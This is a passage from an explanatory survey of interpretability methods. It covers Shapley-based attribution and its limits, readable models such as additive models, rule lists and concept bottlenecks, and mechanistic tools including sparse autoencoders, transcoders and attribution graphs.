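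For long texts, it is only practical to search for the few interactions that matter. *SPEX* (2025) relies on the observation that a small number of interactions often drive a language model's output. With 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions among up to five of them. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*, after noticing that when a large group of words has an important interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX hides random words, records the outputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict them and extracts the interactions from the trees.

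In tests on four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs for new combinations of hidden words roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear equation with one coefficient per input. Scores for single inputs therefore missed much of what these models did with a text. Butler and colleagues say that their method only identifies which combinations of inputs matter. They leave how the model computes with those combinations to research on the model's internal steps.

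Interactions also matter in models of tabular data. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) compares a variable's effect on its own with its effect alongside the case's other variables. Oh labels a variable "amplified" if it works as in the AND example and "redundant" if it works as in the OR example. In random forests trained on four real datasets, 45 to 57% of pairs of variables with nearly equal SHAP scores had different labels. This range covers only the clearest cases (812 of 3,360 entries), and the labels depend on how small an effect must be to be ignored.

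Such labels can be informative about a single variable. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own. Its interaction with the customer's other variables changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, so smoking affected the predicted cost more for some customers than for others.

### The choice of baseline

Every attribution is a comparison with a reference, and a different reference gives different scores. The table shows the Shapley values of the patch and the fever, in that order, for the same patient, who has both signs.

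| Baseline | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Patch but no fever | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Average of all four combinations | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/8 | −1/4, −1/4 |

All of these rows are correct. The patient differs from someone with only a cloudy patch in having a fever, so the fever gets all the credit in the AND model. The average baseline gives the AND and OR models different scores only because they flag people at different rates. The AND model flags a quarter of the combinations, which leaves 3/4 to divide between the two signs, while the OR model flags three quarters, which leaves 1/4.

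Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by an average gradient, so a pixel that matches the baseline always scores 0. With an all-black baseline, the black parts of an X-ray therefore score 0 even if the network relies on their being dark.

Interaction scores also depend on the baseline, and they can be the same for different computations. Using the average baseline, Oh compares an OR model for a patient with both signs and an AND model for a patient with only the first. In both cases, the interaction is −0.25 and the first sign's Shapley value is 1/8. Yet in the OR model each sign makes the other unnecessary, whereas in the AND model the absence of the second sign prevents the first from having an effect. In Oh's tests on trained models, the interaction's value never distinguished these two situations, while the new labels were right about three quarters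 of the time.

### What users cannot infer from the scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its variables, each variable gets the score it would get if the model contained only that variable's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems do not cover plain gradients or LIME.

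The main theorem shows that a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when predicting how the output would respond to a small change in one variable. The theorem applies when the variable can take many values and the model could be any of a rich set of functions, as with neural networks. The models with two yes-or-no variables illustrate the problem but do not meet these conditions.

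A model with a single variable shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the variable is body temperature, the baseline is 37°C and the patient's temperature is 39°C. In one model, the predicted risk rises steadily from 10% at 37°C to 30% at 39°C and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 10% at 37°C to 40% at 38°C, then falls to 30% at 39°C and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of +20 points in both models, but if the patient's temperature drops by half a degree, the predicted risk falls in the first and rises in the second. The proof generalises this by keeping the model's behaviour fixed for inputs close to the patient's and changing the function elsewhere until the score takes any desired value.

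A positive score therefore does not show that raising the variable would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the variable has no effect on the output, although both inferences are common. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that made the second inference when it took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result.

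A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the models people train, so the team ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. For 20 test cases per network, they used each method's scores to judge whether increasing a variable would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tables. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, but the team scored individual pixels, so this result is weak evidence about larger regions.

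The paper's remedy is to test the model directly. A user who wants to know whether a small change in a pixel matters can make random small changes and run the model on them. This works if there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. For a 5% change in one pixel's value and a 1% change in the output, the paper's formula gives each random trial at least a 40% chance of revealing an effect, so five trials are enough to detect it 92% of the time. For ten pixels at once, such as a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. Tests like these can answer specific questions about a model's behaviour that a set of all-purpose scores may not.

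Explanation methods can also score groups of variables. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single variables can fail even for very simple functions, and that group scores avoid this failure. In the AND model, for instance, the patch and the fever together would get a score of 1. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

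### The dispute over SHAP's correctness

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call SHAP scores flawed even when software computes them exactly. One of their examples has two variables, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. The average output over the four combinations is 0.75.

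For the input (1,1), the first variable alone determines the output, yet its SHAP score is 0. Fixing it before the second variable raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel out. The second variable has a score of 0.25, even though it cannot change the output while the first is 1.

Létoffé and colleagues want to keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if fixing the variables in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. The first variable then scores 1 and the second 0. These scores fit their definition of a relevant variable as one that belongs to some smallest set of variables that guarantees the prediction.

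Whether the original scores are wrong depends on the question. They correctly divide up the difference between this output and the average output, and the second variable does contribute to that difference. But they would mislead someone who wants to know which variable would have to change for the prediction to change. The corrected scores are more useful for that question, but they do not show how the variables combine either, since at (1,1) they are 1/2 and 1/2 for AND, OR and XOR alike.

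The team also measured how much the two kinds of score agreed on the top five variables in 11 datasets, using an overlap scale from 0 to 1. They report essentially no correlation. This fits the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0, but not a small dataset on iris flowers, where it was 0.84. The comparison shows only that the two definitions rank variables differently in practice, not that users of SHAP drew false conclusions. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

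### Attribution for language models

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Researchers usually consider a passage influential if deleting it makes the model's answer much less probable. As with LIME, one can repeatedly delete random passages and fit a linear equation to the results, but this requires many model runs for every answer.

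*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention weights to estimate how much each part of the input influences an answer. Language models contain many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier text, and each assigns a weight to every earlier token. The average of these weights is an unreliable guide to influence because the heads have different functions. When one model answered a question about field goals in a football report, one head put high weight on the distances of the goals, while two others put high weight on seemingly unrelated words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore used random deletions, once per model, to learn how much to rely on each head. The resulting scores predicted the effects of deletion about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every answer, with a fraction of the computation.

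The OR example helps to explain why removing an input can fail to show that the model used it. If a model can answer either from the document it is given or from what it learned in training, deleting the document changes little, even if the model did use it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found such an effect with generated biographies, where removing the supposedly important sentences had only a limited impact, whichever method had picked them.

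In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) note that the gradient can be almost zero even where a larger change to the input would alter the output. Their method therefore adds a measure of curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes, and combines it with attention and the effect of hiding each token. Part of their evaluation checked whether the scores pointed to the words that two other language models had marked as evidence for the answer, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

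*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, whereas people want to know about changes as large as replacing a word. Hiding words makes large changes, but it creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training, so the model's response may not be typical. To address this, the paper proposes including text with hidden words in the training.

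### Finding inputs a model should not use

Attribution works best for finding out whether a model uses a certain input. If a model never uses a variable, adding it never changes the output, so its Shapley value is exactly 0, provided the software fills in absent variables without regard to the known ones. A clearly nonzero score is therefore good evidence that the model uses the variable somewhere between the baseline and the input. But a model can also use a variable whose score is 0, as the XOR model shows.

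These scores are enough to distinguish the patch model from the scanner model, which had the same accuracy at the first hospital. When a patient with a cloudy patch and a portable scanner is compared with someone who has neither, the patch model's scores are 1 for the patch and 0 for the scanner, and the scanner model's scores are the reverse. We can tell that a model should not depend on the scanner without knowing how it combines its inputs.

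Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues applied the idea to nine models that answer questions about images. Such models sometimes give the usual answer even when it doesn't match the image, for example by calling a banana yellow when it is not. The researchers first recorded each model's answer when it was given only the text. They then used Shapley values to measure how strongly each word of the question and each region of the image moved the answer based on both text and image towards or away from the text-only answer. A high overall score means that the text largely determined the answer and the image did little to correct it. The calculation does not require knowing the right answer.

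On a benchmark designed to catch this bias, the team sorted the answers into ten equal groups by score. Accuracy was 96% in the group with the lowest scores and 15% in the group with the highest. The benchmark's design probably explains some of this link, since answers from habit are likely to be wrong there. But the scores also helped correct the models. When the team trained eight models to keep the scores low, average accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points. Rewording the prompts using the scores corrected 30.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.9% for a fixed neutral introduction.

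## Can a model be built so that its computation is readable?

Developers can make a model readable by restricting its form before training. For data in tables with meaningful columns, such models are often about as accurate as black-box models. The restricted models built so far for images and text are only partly readable.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the values of the curves:

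g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is the predicted probability p. β₀ is a starting value, the same for everyone, and fⱼ is the curve for variable xⱼ. The function g converts the probability to a scale where adding makes sense, usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

This table shows an invented prediction of the risk of dying from pneumonia.

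| Item | Patient's value | Contribution to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.2 |
| Age | 82 | +0.3 |
| Temperature | 41°C | +0.7 |
| Breaths per minute | 22 | −0.1 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 45 | +0.5 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.2 |
| Total | | −1.0 |

The starting value alone corresponds to a risk of 10%. The total of −1.0 corresponds to 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%.

These numbers are the actual steps of the calculation, though they look like SHAP scores. The reader also has the whole temperature curve, which supports inferences that SHAP scores alone do not. For example, if the curve is at 0 for 37°C, a patient whose fever went away would have a total of −1.7 and a risk of 15%.

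In a sum of separate curves, the effect of a fever on the score cannot depend on whether the X-ray shows a cloudy patch. Developers can allow such interactions by adding terms for pairs of variables, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can view as heat maps. For two yes-or-no signs, the map has only four cells, so a reader can tell an AND model from an OR model at a glance.

### The asthma rule

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. They wanted to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs, and the training procedure kept the ten most useful, so the finished model had 56 terms. One of these terms lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

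In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could therefore have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

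In a mid-1990s project, a program that learned if–then rules had already produced this rule from similar data. Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project, but the team chose logistic regression for use with real patients. They reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too, although nobody had demonstrated it. They knew several ways to repair this fault, but they worried that the networks might contain other harmful patterns that nobody knew to look for, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women, who had also received extra care.

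In an additive model, an expert can remove or change the asthma term. Removing it from the invented example raises the total to −0.8 and the risk to 31%. If a doctor instead sets the contribution to +0.4, the risk becomes 40%. The +0.4 has to come from medical judgment, because the records do not show how patients with asthma would have fared with ordinary care. Test accuracy on the old records cannot confirm the repair either, because the edited model would probably score slightly worse on them.

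Whether the term needs editing depends on how the model will be used. According to *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the original model works well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Reading the other terms revealed more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the team to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because every normal value was entered as 0.

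This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, and the team discussed only the six that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients. People can read any part of such a model, but they could miss a harmful term among thousands.

### Rule lists

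A rule list is a chain of if–then statements in which the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete list for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
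3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with one prior offence matches none of the earlier rules, so the last line applies and the prediction is "no arrest". Anyone can also see that the first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and object to it.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from data on people in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the smallest value of

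(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets the penalty for each rule in a list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to justify its inclusion. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them, many at a time. For the Florida data, it found the best list in under a minute.

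Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet the two have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Florida data. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that three rules can match a long, secret questionnaire. Rudin relies on other studies for the broader claim that complex machine learning does no better at this task.

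### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones, because post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which cases those are.

An explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different variables. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. On this view, the journalists mistook a trend in the predictions for how COMPAS computes them.

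Black-box models are also harder to use well. Judges are supposed to consider the seriousness of the current crime themselves, but many may not know that COMPAS ignores it. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be readable, at least for tables of meaningful variables. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and retraining.

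Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that it would nearly end the use of black-box models in such decisions. That prediction seems right, because failing to find a readable model does not prove that none exists. When many models are equally accurate, which is called the Rashomon effect, there is some hope but no guarantee that one of them is readable.

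Defenders of black-box models reply that requiring a model to be readable reduces accuracy on some tasks, and that for others nobody knows how to build a readable model. Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Rudin also accepts that some high-stakes task may need a complete black box, but reports never having encountered such a task in work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

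### Measured differences in accuracy

The results for tables of data are mixed. They depend heavily on which readable method the researchers tried.

| Task | Readable model (AUC) | Less readable model (AUC) | Readable model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia, 2015 study | Additive with pairs (0.858) | LogitBoost, many small models combined (0.849) | 0.01 ahead |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive with pairs (0.783) | LogitBoost (0.784) | level |
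| Death from pneumonia, another dataset from the 1990s | Logistic regression (0.77) | Neural network (0.86) | 0.09 behind |
| 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, average | Chipper | Random forests | less than 0.1 behind |

The first two rows support Rudin. The choice of readable method also matters, since plain logistic regression scored only 0.843 and 0.752 on the same two tasks. So does the way a variable is entered. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the additive model's smooth curves with ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 40 to 54, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

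In the third row, the readable model available at the time performed worse than the less readable one. Caruana and colleagues did not report an additive model for that dataset, so it is unclear whether one built from curves and pairs would have done as well.

The last row comes from a 2011 study by Johansson and colleagues. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results as an average loss of less than 5% in accuracy and 0.1 in AUC, and calls this a limited penalty. But an AUC loss close to 0.1 would not be small, since it would be about three times the largest difference between any two of the five methods in the 2015 study. The readable methods in the 2011 comparison were mainly decision trees and rule lists, so it does not show how much an additive model would have lost.

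Garouani and colleagues also discuss a 2022 study of public policy tasks by Bell and colleagues, which found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Bell and colleagues measured explainability partly by asking people to predict a model's output and identify its important variables. People did not find the interpretable models inherently easier to explain. These results support Rudin on accuracy but weaken the case for readable models, because people may still misunderstand a computation that they can read in principle.

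Some developers try to combine the benefits of rules and neural networks by training a network with rules built in. In Garouani and colleagues' own tests, correct rules raised accuracy from 85.5% to 85.9% on census data and from 94.4% to 94.7% on DNA sequences. The rules helped more when training data were scarce, adding about 1.4 percentage points on each task. But the network's computation was still unreadable, and the team used SHAP to explain it.

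### Concept bottlenecks

All these tasks have input variables that mean something to people. Images do not, since a curve for the brightness of a single pixel would tell a doctor nothing. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by computing its prediction in two steps:

input → named concepts → prediction

For an X-ray, the first step might give values between 0 and 1 for "cloudy patch", "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart". The second step computes the risk of pneumonia from those three numbers alone. If this step is a weighted sum, people can read it like the table of contributions above. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the diagnosis. The first step is usually a neural network, so how the model computes the value for "cloudy patch" remains hidden.

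The labels can also be misleading, because a concept's value can carry information that its name does not mention. This is called concept leakage. For example, a network might give "cloudy patch" a value of 0.90 when there is a patch, but 0.99 if staff also used a portable scanner. A reader would take both values to mean that a patch is present. But if the second step computes the log odds of pneumonia as 50 × (patch − 0.945), the result is −2.25 without the portable scanner and +2.25 with it. The scanner alone therefore raises the predicted risk from about 10% to about 90%.

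The formula in the second step would still show correctly how the prediction depends on the value called "cloudy patch", but the name would be wrong. Leakage can arise because training rewards accurate predictions, and extra information in the concept values makes predictions more accurate. Developers can discourage it by training the second step on the true concept labels instead of the network's estimates, but then the second step is not trained on the imperfect estimates it will receive in use.

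### A language model with named concepts

In 2026, the company Guide Labs applied the idea to text with Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes, Steerling-8B fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, instead of writing strictly from left to right. For each position, 32 layers of computation produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Most language models turn h directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

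h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones, which it learns without labels. Each concept has a list of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per position, and the residual is whatever remains. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual.

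The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts, so they would add up even if the concepts were useless. The share of the score that comes from the concepts is more informative. Guide Labs puts it at 88% before instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) and 89% after. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person could read in words.

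Guide Labs named the concepts by having a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouping the roughly 500 million tags into concepts. A second model used these concepts to label the roughly 11 billion passages of training text. In a small study, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of each concept. The machine-made names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

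To limit leakage, Guide Labs had the model compute its output from the true concept labels early in training, then gradually switch to its own estimates. A language model also rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens the concept promoted most, averaging 3.77 out of 5 before instruction tuning. This rating would not detect a concept called "sports" that also carried information about gender if the tokens it promoted were about sports. None of the paper's four main measures tests for leakage directly.

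Training used 1.35 trillion tokens before instruction tuning. The table compares the model's average benchmark scores with those of five older open models of similar size (LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, DeepSeek, LLaDA and OLMo 2).

| Stage | Steerling-8B | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 57.3 |
| After instruction tuning, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 45.4 |

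The gap doubles after instruction tuning, though on different benchmarks. It can't be attributed to readability alone, because the other models were trained on different data and with at least twice as much computation. For a fairer test, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept parts on the same data. It concluded that the concept parts reduce performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's training computation, so applying the conclusion to a model of that size is an extrapolation.

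Another experiment gives a clearer idea of how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose. When Guide Labs removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, forcing everything through the concepts, accuracy on a test of choosing sensible sentence endings fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%. Guide Labs kept the residual. Even without it, much of the computation would have gone through unnamed concepts.

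People can edit the concepts, as they can the asthma term. Adding a concept's numbers to h should push the text towards that topic. At first this failed for about a third of the concepts tested, however strong the push, because the model's training had not included such changes. After training that included them, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. On a measure combining this score with text quality, editing did about as well as naming the concept in the prompt had done with the earlier version.

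A user can see which concepts contributed most to any passage that Steerling-8B generates, which input tokens had the most influence on it, and which training passages are most similar to it, though those training passages need not have caused the output. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model, and the 32 layers that produce h are no easier to read than those of other language models. A user can learn that the concept "state elections" made a word more likely, but not how the layers arrived at that concept.

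## Can the steps inside a neural network be traced?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks that were not designed to be readable turn inputs into predictions. Researchers can trace parts of some computations and confirm what they find by changing the network's internal values. They cannot yet do this for everything a large model computes, and they disagree about whether they ever will.

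### What activations can show

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after setting negative sums to zero. A language model holds a list of thousands of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers in two stages. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, then a block of neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's list separately. Researchers can record all of these activations exactly, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

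Many neurons also respond to more than one thing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores concepts as overlapping patterns of neurons. This lets 1,000 neurons represent more than 1,000 concepts.

Suppose two neurons store three concepts as the patterns cat (1, 0), car (−0.5, 0.87) and boat (−0.5, −0.87). When several concepts are present, the neurons' activations are the sum of their patterns. To read a concept back, later layers multiply each activation by the corresponding number in that concept's pattern and add the two results.

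| Concepts present | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons can represent three concepts if later layers discard negative readings and all three concepts rarely occur together, but neither neuron then has a meaning of its own.

### Probes and activation patching

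A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

Suppose a pneumonia network has two neurons in its middle layer: p, which is 1 if the X-ray shows a cloudy patch, and s, which is 1 if staff used a portable scanner. The rest of the network computes the log odds of pneumonia as 4p + 0s − 2. A probe could detect the scanner perfectly from s, even though s has no effect on the prediction. Likewise, the hospital-identifying network in the study by Zech and colleagues showed that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but did not show that the pneumonia networks used it.

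Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on one input, overwrite a chosen activation with its value from another input, and let the computation continue. For a patient with both signs, the invented network gives log odds of 2, or a risk of 88%. Overwriting s with 0 leaves the risk at 88%, while overwriting p with 0 lowers it to 12%.

The replacement can also be zero or an average over many inputs, and the choice can change the result, as the choice of baseline does for attributions. A patch with no effect does not prove that the network never uses the patched activation, since a second route may keep the output the same, as in the OR model.

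### Sparse autoencoders

Patching single neurons is not very informative if each one mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

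‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity in z, with strength λ. Each position in z is a candidate internal feature. Researchers label it by looking at the texts or images that activate it most.

With the penalty, an imperfect reconstruction can have a lower loss than a perfect one. Suppose λ is 0.1. Four features with activations of 1.5 each might reconstruct x perfectly, for a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. One feature with an activation of 3 might leave an error of 0.2, for a loss of 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. Training would favour the single feature, which is easier to interpret but leaves out part of x.

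The information a sparse autoencoder fails to capture can matter a lot to the model's performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to report the damage as a rise in loss on an ordinary scale, which made it look small. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls.

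### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network gets from there to the next. A transcoder has nearly the same design, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

MLP(x) is the block's real output, and TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction of it. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP, using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons.

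In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on the way to an output. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to image generators and set out the calculation in detail. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, then add back the transcoder's error so that the output stays the same.
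3. Fix the attention weights and the scaling of activations at their values for this prompt. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the errors and the prompt, plus a constant.
4. Start from the output, or from any feature of interest, and work backwards. A source's contribution is its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target.
5. Repeat this for the most important sources, and remove those with little influence.
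6. Group features with similar meanings and label the groups.
7. Change a group's activations in the model and see whether the output changes as the graph suggests.

The last step is essential because the graph describes a version of the model with its MLPs replaced, and the original may respond differently when its activations change. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also cannot show why the attention heads drew on some words and not others.

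### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could have produced "Austin" from a learned association between the two cities, or in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph contained both a path through features for Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

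The table shows how such a graph works, with invented numbers.

| Target | Contributions to its input |
|---|---|
| "Say Austin" | Texas 50%, "say a capital" 30%, Dallas 10%, error 10% |
| Texas | Dallas 80%, the word "state" 10%, error 10% |
| "Say a capital" | the word "capital" 90%, error 10% |

Multiplying the shares along each route and adding the results gives the total influence of Dallas on the answer. The direct route gives 10% and the route through Texas gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, for a total of 50%. The errors add up in the same way, giving 10% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 10% = 18%. An error of 10% at every step therefore becomes 18% after two steps, and a longer chain would leave more unexplained.

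To test the graph, the Anthropic team turned down the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which shows that later steps take whichever state is present and produce its capital. The result is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because a probe might find "Texas" in the activations even if the model got to Austin by the direct route alone.

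In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) repeated the test on 100 such questions with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The middle step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. Their software found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the features were there but the software missed them. Setting the group's activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. This was true even for questions the model originally got wrong, so a model can represent the right state and still name the wrong capital.

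Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples come from the cases where the method worked best. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reported that when transcoders replaced the MLPs without any correction for errors, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

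### Labelling graphs automatically

Grouping and labelling the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. It described each feature from five texts that activated it and from the words the feature made more or less likely. It then sorted the descriptions into groups and merged or dropped the weaker ones. Processing a heavily pruned graph cost about 5 cents, and a dense one about 60 cents.

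To compare the automatic groups with groups people had made on 15 graphs, the team gave a language model the description of a group and ten feature descriptions, only one of which belonged to the group. The model picked the right one 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81% for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% by chance. When it had to pick out texts that activated the group, it scored 82% for both kinds of group.

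These scores show that the labels fit the features, but they don't show that the groups match the steps of the computation. The software ignored each feature's position in the network and how influence flowed between features, both of which people often consider. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

Because labelling takes few resources, it can also be used to search for unexpected behaviour. The team labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten. In one of the two that stood out, the text read that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign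 that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features might reflect only the next word.

### Tracing an image generator

Mazur and colleagues applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a written prompt. The network's activations change from step to step, so the team gave each transcoder the current step as an input. Without this input, the transcoders for text had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

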